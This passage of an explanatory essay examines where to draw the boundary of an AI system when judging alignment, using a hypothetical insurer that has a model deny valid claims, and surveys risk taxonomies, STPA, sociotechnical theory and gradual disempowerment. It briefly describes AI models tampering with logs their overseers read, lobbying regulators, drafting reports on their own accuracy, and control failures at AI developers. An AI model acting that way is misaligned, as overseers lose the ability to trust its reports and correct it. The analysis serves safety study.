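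Their practical standard is a partial ordering, which ranks options only where people broadly agree. A system violates social alignment if it chooses an option that society generally agrees is worse than another it could have chosen. Almost everyone would agree that an insurer should pay the claims its policy covers, so the managers' instruction conflicts with the ordering. People disagree much more about how long an insurer may delay a doubtful claim while it looks for fraud, so slowness alone would not usually justify calling the system socially misaligned.

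A system can harm outsiders and still be socially aligned. For example, a firm whose AI wins customers from a rival imposes a large cost on the rival, but most countries permit competition. Whether a system is socially aligned also depends on which society the assessor has in mind. Korinek and Balwit apply the idea to groups, countries and the whole world, and a system that serves a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers is socially aligned at the level of that company. If the denials keep the insurer profitable and its staff approve, the model could be socially aligned within the firm but misaligned within the country.

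### Misuse, accidents and structural causes

*Misuse* can occur without any divergence between an AI system and its user. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as a case where the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI changes what the user can accomplish. The paper writes this as C_eff = f(C_user, C_AI, X), where C_eff is the user's capability with assistance, C_user is the user's capability without it, C_AI is the system's capability, and X is any outside access the two have together. The formula is schematic, contains no measured values, and does not assume that AI always helps. The insurer's managers could have denied valid claims without a model, but a model with access to everyone's earlier files (part of X) can pick out the claimants least likely to appeal. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. The model might follow the managers' instructions and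 also give weight to postcodes without being asked to.

The developer's wishes complicate this. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these may be different parties, as they are at the insurer. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take the developer's intent as the standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against that intent, and "knowingly" is broad enough to include a bias instilled by training. They add *mistakes*, in which the system does not know that its output will cause harm, and *structural risks*, which arise among several people, organisations or AI systems and which changing any one of them would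 not have prevented.

Under this scheme the insurer is a user, and its managers' wishes are no longer the standard. If the developer forbids customers to use the model to deny valid claims, the managers are misusing it. If the developer designed and sold it for that purpose, the denials fit none of the four areas, because they do not go against the developer's intent and the managers could have prevented them by giving a different instruction. Shah and colleagues state that their areas are not exhaustive, so this does not contradict them, but their scheme has no place for a developer who intends the harm.

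The word "structural" comes from an older argument. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the common practice of dividing the risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. They argued that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, and proposed also looking at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it. They mention the theory that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the timetables mattered.

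Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse and accidents from structural causes by imagining a change in one person's conduct. If a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, the misuse or accident perspective is adequate. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the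 self-driving unit.

The first explanation in this story was wrong, and investigators corrected it with better evidence. The later change of category needs no new facts about the car, because it depends on what the assessor includes in the system. If the assessor includes only the car, its failure to brake was an accident. If the assessor also includes the engineers, the failure resulted from a deliberate choice, though nobody wanted a death. If the assessor adds the chief executive and the competing firms, the cause is largely structural, since other engineers in the same position might well have made the same choice.

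The insurer's denials can also change category. They are misuse if we consider only the managers and the model. But if every rival does the same, and any insurer that paid in full would have to raise its prices and lose its customers, then replacing the managers would change little and the cause would be structural.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the older division into accident and misuse distorts the most likely cases. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), but his point also applies to the insurer. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently, knowing that other people will bear some of the risk. He thinks calling the result an accident excuses the companies by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen it, while calling it misuse suggests that they intended harm, when they were only willing to accept a risk for their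 own benefit.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Steven Byrnes replied that people are blamed for accidents all the time, and that there is a fairly solid difference between an AI doing what its designers intended and doing what they never wanted. Krueger answered that this difference is less solid than it looks, because intentions are best seen as incomplete specifications. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries at war each had a powerful AI that obeyed its generals, and everyone died in the crossfire, he would call it neither. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, objected that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point.

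### Scoring a population of people and machines

Another option is to give the operator no special position. Kierans and colleagues do this in their conflict score, which counts people and AI systems as members of one population. They divide the matters at stake into *problem areas*, such as groceries or road safety, and each agent holds at most one goal in each area. They give every pair of goals a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). An agent without a goal in an area conflicts with nobody in that area. The misalignment score for an area is the probability that two agents drawn at random have incompatible goals.

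When there are two goals and they exclude each other, the formula is

P = 2ab / [n(n − 1)]

where a and b are the numbers of agents holding each goal and n is the size of the population. With more than two goals, one adds a term for each pair of them.

At the insurer, let nine managers and the model share the goal of denying certain valid claims, while the claimants want the company to pay them. Some clerks do not mind either way. These are the scores for different populations:

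| Population | Number of agents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and model | 10 | 0 |
| Managers, model and 10 claimants | 20 | 0.53 |
| Managers, model, 10 claimants and 10 clerks | 30 | 0.23 |
| Managers, model and 90 claimants | 100 | 0.18 |
| 10 claimants alone | 10 | 0 |

Adding ten claimants raises the score from 0 to 0.53, because 100 of the 190 possible pairs now have opposing goals. Then removing the managers and the model returns it to 0, since the claimants agree with one another.

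The fourth row shows that a low score does not mean little harm. With 90 claimants, nine times as many people stand to lose, but the score falls to 0.18 because two agents drawn at random will usually both be claimants. The score measures how divided a population is, so it is highest when the population splits evenly and can be very low when a small group harms a large one. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not consider hierarchy or power. Every agent is equally likely to be drawn, and they advise against changing this because they want the model to help align AI more fairly. Omitting power is a serious limitation when judging an operator, because power over the AI model is what distinguishes the managers from the claimants.

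The full formula also includes a weight from 0 to 1 for how much each problem area matters to each agent. It multiplies the conflict between two agents by the geometric mean of their weights (the square root of the product), then averages across areas to give the overall score. Kierans and colleagues apply this to a shop, its recommender system and a customer, using illustrative numbers. For groceries, where all three have roughly compatible goals, the score is 0.09. For household goods it is 0.42, because the recommender's goal is to maximise the bill while the customer is trying not to buy on impulse.

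In their numbers, leaving the operator (here, the shop) out of the assessment raises the household score from 0.42 to 0.70, while leaving out the customer lowers it to 0.25. The score rises without the shop because the shop has less conflict with either the customer or the recommender than they have with each other. The 0.25 for the shop and its recommender is roughly a measure of direct alignment, and the much higher 0.70 for the customer and the recommender reflects a conflict that a test of direct alignment would miss.

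A second case concerns an autonomous vehicle that meets an unexpected pedestrian in CARLA, a driving simulator. Kierans and colleagues use eight problem areas, taken from events that a CARLA competition penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian, running a red light or blocking the route. Vehicles and pedestrians share the goal of avoiding all eight, but the researchers assume the two groups may conflict over how. They based the vehicles' weights on the competition's penalties and estimated the pedestrians' weights themselves. They simulated 1,000 agents, varying the proportions of vehicles and pedestrians. Misalignment was highest when the two groups were equal in number, but it was low almost throughout, even when the researchers assumed complete conflict.

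The low result comes mostly from averaging. With equal groups and complete conflict, the weights give a score of about 0.35 for hitting a pedestrian but only about 0.11 when averaged across all eight areas, because the pedestrians care very little about matters such as the car keeping an appropriate speed. Choosing which problem areas to include is therefore a boundary judgment, and so is choosing the population, which here includes vehicles and pedestrians but no manufacturer. In the Uber crash, the important decision was to switch off the brake. An analysis with this population would compare the car's goals with the pedestrian's and leave out the engineers who made that decision.

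### The case for keeping the operator outside

Developers have a practical reason to leave the operator out of the system. Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy, and a hostile user requires different remedies from a hostile AI. If the insurer's model had misunderstood its instructions, the developer could improve its training or how people supervise it. But training a model to follow instructions more accurately would not help when the instructions are the problem. Structural risks are even harder for a developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions, so Shah and colleagues leave them out of their plan.

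However, a developer can do a lot to limit what operators do. Shah and colleagues themselves recommend training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and monitoring what users do. The developer could teach the insurer's model to refuse to deny valid claims, or stop licensing it to the company. A developer can therefore fix some problems that come from the operator as well as some that come from the model. A regulator, who can fine the insurer or change the rules for all its competitors, has even less reason to draw the boundary at what a developer can fix.

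Another argument is that if every harmful business that uses AI counts as a misaligned system, "misaligned" may come to mean little more than "bad", which would make it harder to discuss AI that does what nobody wanted. Byrnes needs a way to distinguish such AI from AI used by villains, because he reports that newcomers often assume a warning about AI catastrophe must be about villains, even after he has told them repeatedly that he means something else.

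An assessor can preserve the distinction and still include the operator in the system by stating the charge precisely. "The managers and the model together aim to deny claims that the policy covers" is a statement about goals, and it would be false of a case in which a patient went unpaid because a hospital entered the wrong code. The assessor can also add that the model did exactly as the managers asked. The argument from clarity does count against an assessor who says only that "the AI was misaligned" when the fault lay in the instructions.

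### The case for bringing the operator in

A system can do more harm because it is obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. Its operators could use such a system to seize power only if it reliably acted on their goals, so catastrophic misuse requires a sufficient degree of alignment. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of such misuse, though they hold that AI could in principle be aligned without adding to it. They also suggest that the same tradeoff might exist for present systems, with less at stake. If the insurer's model ignored its managers' instructions, they could not use it to single out the people least likely to appeal. A model that followed those instructions more reliably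 would score better on tests of direct alignment, even as it made the company better at wronging its customers.

The usual reply is that "misuse" already describes this. Evan Murphy, another commenter on Krueger's post, considers it a good term for cases where AI is aligned with operators whose goals conflict with the values of people at large. An assessor who reports that the model is aligned and that the managers are misusing it has hidden nothing. This answer works when someone has examined the managers, but a developer who tests only the model would report that it is aligned and never discover the misuse. The word also fits poorly when the operator is merely indifferent. Mark did not build his recommender to polarise anyone, and he may have broken no rule, so an assessor could easily find neither misalignment nor misuse.

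A harder objection concerns who sets the standard once the operator's wishes no longer do. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist running AI on society's behalf would become a dictator if he misread society's preferences or if they changed. An assessor who judges that the managers are acting against "the goals of society" could misread those goals too. The partial ordering gives some protection because it limits the charge of misalignment to matters on which people broadly agree. People broadly agree that the managers should not deny valid claims, but there is no such agreement about much of what insurers do.

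Including the operator also makes sense of a remedy that Korinek and Balwit favour, which is for society to impose some norms directly on AI systems when their operators do not comply with social norms. One advantage is that such norms can be easier to check, as bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than it was in individual loan officers. For example, a law might require any model that screens insurance claims to refuse to deny those it finds to be covered. The insurer's model would then disobey its managers, and an assessor who judged it only by their wishes would have to call it misaligned and record its refusal as a defect. Judging the model by the law instead would give the right verdict on it, but if the managers were still left outside the boundary, the assessment would omit that they had asked for the denials.

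## Why include people and institutions at all?

The case for counting managers and clerks as part of the system predates AI, going back to a 1951 paper on British coal miners by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of London's Tavistock Institute. Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, calls it the founding text of *sociotechnical systems theory*, which treats a workplace's equipment and the relations among its workers as parts of one system.

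Before mechanisation, miners worked in small groups, often of two or three men, on a short stretch of coal. Each group did the whole job, including cutting and loading the coal and propping up the roof, and set its own pace. Mechanical cutters and conveyor belts made it possible to work a single long wall of coal. The new method divided the job among about 40 men on three shifts. One shift cut into the coal, the next moved the conveyor and extended the tunnels, and the last loaded the coal. Most men now had a single task. A shift that left its work unfinished could disrupt the work of another shift, whose men it never met.

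Output was disappointing, and Trist and Bamforth found miners blaming other shifts and staying away from work. They inferred that the new method depended on cooperation between the shifts but had broken up the small groups in which miners used to cooperate. An engineer who tested only the cutter and the conveyor would have found that both worked.

The mines did not have to organise work this way to use the machinery. Wellcome Collection's *National Coal Board (NCB)*, a catalogue entry for the Tavistock's papers, records that Tavistock researchers went on to study a change from "conventional" to "composite" working in longwall mines in the 1950s. Trist later described teams that regulated themselves and shared their pay equally, practising what he and Bamforth had called "responsible autonomy". The 1951 study relied on observation and miners' accounts, so it cannot show how much of the trouble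 came from the new work groups and how much from, say, noise and dust. But the later teams show that a mine could change its organisation and keep its machines, just as the insurer could drop the quota and keep its model.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) turned this outlook into an engineering method. Leveson told the trade magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because they result from the design of the system and how its parts interact. Engineers can't explain such accidents by looking for the part that broke, as they traditionally did, or prevent them by making each part more reliable. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Somebody or something has to keep the system within limits, called safety constraints, and an accident means that the existing controls did not enforce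 them.

A controller in this sense can be a person, an organisation or a machine. It issues commands, which Leveson calls control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also needs a way to choose its commands and a picture of what it controls, called its *process model*. The clerk's process model includes the belief that the AI is nearly always right. If the AI gets worse and nobody tells the clerk, that belief will be out of date, and the clerk will make mistakes while working exactly as before.

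A *control structure* is the set of layers through which people, organisations and machines constrain one another. The constraints need not be direct orders. A presentation posted online by AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, lists culture, courts, insurance and people's own incentives as forms of control, along with regulation and engineering design.

The insurer's control structure starts with the regulator, which sets rules for handling claims and can fine the company. The regulator receives complaints and an annual report. The managers control the clerks through the quota and written guidance, and receive a daily count of closed files. They also choose the model's instructions and settings, and see a monthly figure for its accuracy. The developer controls the model through training but knows only what the insurer reports about its use. The clerk controls the decision on each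 claim by confirming or overruling the model's recommendation. The model controls nothing directly, but its recommendation acts as feedback because it is a large part of what the clerk sees. The appeals office can reverse a decision, but only when a claimant contests it.

Under this description, the managers' quota is part of the system, even though nobody uses it to inspect a claim, because it is a control action that managers impose on clerks. The description also shows that the appeals office does not tell clerks which of their denials it has reversed, so clerks could confirm the same kind of wrongful denial for years without learning that it was wrong.

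### One wrong confirmation, step by step

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems before an accident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes its four steps, which the insurer could apply to a clerk's confirmation of a recommendation.

In the first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw the boundary, usually around whatever the people commissioning the analysis can control to some degree. Here the loss is that a patient has to pay a medical bill that the insurer owed. The analysts then name the *hazards*, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The hazard here is that a valid claim goes unapproved, which leads to a loss if the patient has no savings and does not appeal. The analysts then restate the hazard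 as a safety constraint that rules it out, so the insurer must approve every valid claim by its deadline. If the insurer fails to do this, a second constraint requires it to find and correct the error before the patient has to pay.

The second step is to draw the control structure. In the third, analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities:

| How a control action can be unsafe | The clerk's confirmation |
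|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The clerk never confirms a correct recommendation to pay, so the claim stays open |
| The controller takes it | The clerk confirms a recommendation to deny a valid claim |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or out of order | The clerk confirms a denial before the hospital's records arrive |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | Does not apply, since confirming takes a single click |

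If the analysts choose the second row, their last step is to look for explanations. The clerk may have had correct information and still made the wrong choice. For example, the file may have shown that the claim was covered, but the clerk, with three minutes per file, had learned to confirm anything that did not look odd. Or the feedback may have been incomplete, because the hospital's letter was still waiting to be scanned and the screen showed only the word "deny".

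Analysts using STPA also look for ways the hazard could arise after the right decision. For example, the clerk overrules the model, but the software fails to save the change and sends the denial letter anyway. Or the approval goes through, but the insurer sends the money to a closed bank account. A more accurate model would make fewer wrong recommendations, but it would not fix the software or update the account details.

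The analysis suggests changes that people who never touch the model could make. Managers could change the quota, and the appeals office could send its reversals back to the clerks. Leveson writes in the slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* that "Humans do not work in a vacuum". Telling the clerk to be more careful would leave the three-minute limit in place. STPA does not estimate how often each scenario happens, though, so the insurer would still have to count wrongful denials to learn whether it meets its 2% limit.

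### What the method finds at an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic company that develops advanced AI and lets a coding agent work on the company's software. They based it on material published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and assumed it had safeguards such as monitoring, restricted permissions and human review of code. From top to bottom, their control structure consists of a safety and security office, the software engineers, the agent and the company's code.

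They identified eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. One unsafe control action that can lead to this hazard is a shutdown command that the safety office sends too late, after the agent has produced something dangerous. In one scenario, the office knows it has to act, but the company's procedure for deciding takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the office. Both failures can happen even if everyone understands the danger, and testing the agent alone would not reveal them.

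Carlucci and colleagues also read the developers' published safety policies as if they were design documents. They found a named team with authority to put a model into internal use temporarily before its audit is complete, but no named counterpart with authority to cut its use back. They note that one may exist without appearing in public documents. They also asked how controls that work as designed could weaken through ordinary use. For example, when the agent hands over its code with an explanation, a reviewer who reads the explanation first may end up checking whether the code fits it instead of judging the code independently. A clerk who reads the model's reasons before opening the file could do the same.

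These results are a list of things for a developer to check, not evidence that real companies have these problems. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and confirmed none of the scenarios in practice. They used a language model to propose the candidate scenarios, and they accept that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same documents.

Including an institution also leaves open whose losses count. All six losses in this analysis are the developer's, such as lost revenue, a damaged reputation or loss of human control over its code. Carlucci and colleagues recognise that the public could suffer much worse losses, but leave those to a higher level of analysis because mixing the two would make the study too diffuse. If the insurer followed their example, it could list "loss of revenue" and leave out the patient's unpaid bill. STPA would then help it protect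 its revenue without considering whether the patient's bill was paid.

The method is also less developed for mixed groups of people and machines. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used it to build prompts for finding the causes of loss of control in systems that contain AI. But they worked with one controller and one controlled process, and said they had not fully addressed hybrid human–AI controllers or systems with no single controller. A clerk who decides claims on a model's advice is arguably part of a hybrid controller.

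A 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a further difficulty that AI raises. A valve in a chemical plant cannot influence the managers who control it, but AI can act on any level of the structure that is supposed to control it, for example by tampering with the logs that its overseers read or by helping a company lobby its regulator. This can happen even when the system is not hostile. If the insurer's managers ask the model to draft the monthly report on its own accuracy, part of their feedback comes from the system they are trying to control.

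### The framing trap

Researchers on fairness in machine learning ran into a similar problem. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Andrew Selbst and colleagues, 2019) describes several mistakes that technical researchers make when they separate a model from its social setting. One is the *framing trap*, the failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, will be enforced. The paper's main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The software's designers may make the scores fair by some statistical measure, but a judge decides who goes to jail, and judges may follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others.

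The same thing could happen at the insurer. Suppose the model wrongly recommends denying 4% of valid claims from people who write fluent letters and 4% from people who do not. If clerks then overturn three quarters of the errors for the fluent writers but only one quarter for the others, the insurer wrongly denies 1% of valid claims in one group and 3% in the other. Equalizing the model's error rates would not close this gap, because they are already equal.

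Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing boundaries that include both people and machines. Their definition also implies a minimum size for the boundary. If the standard is that an insurer's denials should be fair, the boundary has to include every step that can change a denial, so it includes the clerk and the appeals office. But the definition doesn't imply a maximum size. Hospitals affect denials through the forms they submit, and schools affect them by teaching people to write letters, yet few assessors would put schools inside the insurer's boundary.

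Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz also put people inside the boundary in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, but they leave it to developers and the people affected to decide where the boundary lies. This could lead to a different result at the insurer. An analyst who starts from "fair denials" might leave out the eight months an appeal takes, since the wait does not change who wins. Claimants who took part in the decision would probably insist on including it.

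### Putting people into the risk equation

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose to represent people and organisations by a number. Engineers commonly define risk as a set of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and its consequences. Flehmig and colleagues add a factor for *socio-technical alignment*, or STA:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here s is a scenario, f its likelihood and c its consequences. STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value means people, technology and organisation fit together well enough to reduce it, and a higher value means a poor fit increases it.

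The factor has three components. The technical component includes whether operators can find out what the AI system does and where its limits are. The human component covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust in the system. The organisational component covers training and safety culture. All three have to be good for STA to fall below 1.

Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a facility that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives the operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The paper compares a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. A conventional analysis would typically conclude that the additions reduce risk because the AI will miss fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions could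 also increase risk. Operators may not understand the monitor, their job becomes more complicated, and someone has to decide what operators should do when the monitor and the AI disagree.

This is a sensible warning, but nobody can yet measure the factor. Flehmig and colleagues do not give it a value for either design. They do not specify how to combine its three components or whether to weight them equally, and they leave developing measurable stand-ins for each component to future work. They acknowledge that the example is not a formal validation. They also say only that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction", so an engineer who had a value for the factor, such as 1.5, would not know exactly how to apply it.

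If it does mean ordinary multiplication, the insurer example has two more problems. The quota raised wrongful denials from 100 to 360, a factor of 3.6, well above the maximum of 2. The count also already includes the clerk's behaviour, through the overturn rate, so multiplying the total by a factor for poor working conditions would count the quota twice. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the ordinary equation can capture these influences implicitly, but worry that analysts will overlook them. An analyst could avoid that by asking how training, trust and workload affect the likelihood of each scenario. That would also show which scenario to fix, unlike a single factor for the whole facility.

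### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be asked or answered by looking at a model alone. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the criminal never has to show the model, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

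The insurer's managers could exploit the same ignorance. They might ask the model for a list of claimants who have never appealed a decision. A company could use such a list to explain the appeals process to its customers or to identify those it could safely cheat.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must mainly be outside the model, where people use its output. Email scanners, for example, can check the link. They think this argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures than to misuse. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong medical or legal advice, which is close to the clerk's situation.

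They were writing in March 2024, mostly about models given little more than the user's request. An agent with access to the insurer's internal messages might discover why the managers want the list. The argument is therefore weaker when a model has more context, although managers can still hide their purpose by keeping it out of the files.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. A law teacher who commented on the original essay at AI as Normal Technology argued that people can misuse planes and medicines too, but societies still go to great lengths to make them safe in ordinary use.

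Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate judging safety from improving it. Suppose the developer halves the model's errors, so that it wrongly recommends denying 200 of 10,000 valid claims instead of 400. Under the quota, the clerk overturns 10% of these and leaves 180, so the insurer meets its 2% limit without help from appeals. It would just meet the limit even if the clerk stopped checking. Cullen is right that changing the model can be the best remedy. But, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the model's original 4% error rate did not determine whether the insurer would pass.

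They still disagree about emphasis. "Defences must mainly be outside the model" is a general rule about misuse, while Cullen wants people to decide case by case. The rule is convincing for phishing and for the list of claimants, because the model lacks the information it would need. It is less convincing when the model has that information, such as when the managers tell it outright to deny valid claims. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds many of the criticisms of governing AI through its models compelling, but aims to structure the debate, not settle it.

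Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with information unavailable to a single model, while Großmann's claim that alignment "does not compose" is about groups. He concludes that people have to establish alignment again at each level of organisation. This is compatible with Cullen's view, since Großmann also considers aligning models an important way to control risk. It conflicts only with the belief that a good enough model would make the other levels safe.

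One of his examples concerns institutions that depend on the effort it takes to use them. Anyone could submit hundreds of applications or legal filings, but few people had the time. AI can make this easy enough to overwhelm offices designed for the number people could submit on their own. Suppose every claimant at the insurer gets an AI assistant that drafts an appeal whenever it has any chance of success. Each assistant does what its user wants. But if the appeals office can handle 200 appeals a month and receives 5,000, the people with the strongest cases may wait longest for their money.

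Großmann doubts that anyone can solve alignment once and for all, because the work has to start again at each level. Leveson would consider this ordinary engineering, since she expects safety to depend on interactions and would give each level its own constraints and feedback. Großmann's argument therefore supports including institutions, but it does not show that they are impossible to control.

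### When the people leave and the institution stays

The arguments so far for including people have assumed that they will remain part of the collective. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider what might happen if AI takes over more and more of people's work. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human needs partly because they depended on human participation. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. People who are needed can bargain, refuse or leave. As AI replaces them, institutions lose this reason to look after them, and people could gradually lose influence over their own societies even if no AI system tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues also expect these losses to reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence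 the law.

AI can replace most of the people in an institution without changing the institution's name or boundary. Suppose an insurer starts with 50 clerks, and AI agents take over the files of those who retire. Some years later, one model decides appeals and another proposes quotas and guidance, which the managers usually approve. The company still has the same licence and a department called "claims review". An assessor who draws the boundary around the insurer draws the same line in the last year as in the first, but there are hardly any people left inside it.

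Tests of each model could easily miss this. Suppose the insurer lets an agent replace a clerk only if it overturns as many wrong recommendations as the clerk did, and applies a similar rule to the appeals office. Every model passes its test and wrongful denials stay at 180 in 10,000, so an assessor who looks only at this number would see no change.

But the insurer has lost people who might have objected. Suppose the managers order their staff to deny valid claims from people who seldom appeal, and each clerk independently has a 2% chance of reporting this to the regulator. With 50 clerks, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five clerks, it is about 10%. Fifty copies of the same model do not restore the original protection, because they are likely to respond in much the same way. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* makes this point about AI research,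 where automation could mean fewer whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny.

It would be worth testing whether the model refuses such an order, but the result would cover only one model's response to one order. It would not show that the company no longer needs to keep any clerks willing to work for it, or that reviewers and appeals now rely on the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes. STPA could reveal these changes if the analysts ask who or what fills each position and repeat the analysis when that changes. Two of the hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list closely fit the later insurer. One is that important feedback passes only through automated components before it reaches a person, and the other is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria for evaluating it.

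In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the premise of this story. They argue that people and institutions will continue to mediate AI's effects. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. On this view, the insurer's clerks would become supervisors who set limits for the agents and investigate unusual cases, and the company would still need them. Großmann agrees that institutions mediate AI's effects, but replies that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks.

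Kulveit and colleagues argue about where present incentives could lead, but they have not measured such a change across a society. Their argument also depends on people having provided protection in the first place. At the insurer, clerks working under the quota confirmed 90% of the wrong recommendations, and an agent without a quota might treat claimants better than they did. Still, the two views lead to different expectations about the company. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an inspector who visits in ten years should find employees with the time, information and authority to stop the agents, and records showing that they sometimes do. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the inspector may find that employees approve whatever the agents propose.

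## When do people and machines count as one agent?

An assessor who accuses a group of pursuing the wrong goal has to show that the group has a goal. An organisation's name is poor evidence of this, since an insurer can keep its name and licence while AI agents replace most of its clerks. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed better tests. One is whether a person and a tool are so closely coupled that they think as a single system. Another is whether a group has beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them. The most recent is whether the group is a *collective agent*, meaning that people can predict its joint behaviour well by treating it as one agent with its own goal.

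### Close coupling

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that some thinking happens outside the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant in the player's brain turned the shape, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat turning it on a screen differently.

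Their best-known case is about belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. On their view, if he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed the museum was there, even if his brain were exactly the same.

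Clark and Chalmers rely on four features of Otto's case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can find the information easily, and he accepts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are unsure whether a belief requires this. Another person could serve the same purpose as the notebook if there were enough trust, reliance and access. They mention a basketball coach whose wife remembered people's names for him.

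At the insurer, the model's recommendation appears on the screen with every file, so the clerk can always consult it easily. Whether the clerk accepts it automatically depends on the quota. A clerk with enough time overturns 75% of the wrong recommendations, and so doesn't trust the model automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook. Under the quota, the clerk confirms 90% of the wrong recommendations. The hurried clerk and the model come close to being one thinking system only because the clerk has nearly stopped checking. The managers could separate them again by allowing more time for each file. The appeals office exists to question denials, so it stays outside this system unless its staff also start accepting whatever the model recommended.

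In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They object that Clark considers only how a thing interacts with a thinker and ignores what goes on inside the thing. The alleged mistake is called the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, describe as inferring that x and y make up some larger thing z because x is coupled to y. Lassiter and Kagan dispute the charge, as does Piredda (2017) in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. Piredda reports that Adams and Aizawa accept that extended thinking is logically possible but deny that it occurs. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that Adams and Aizawa's arguments do not undermine the case for the extended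 mind.

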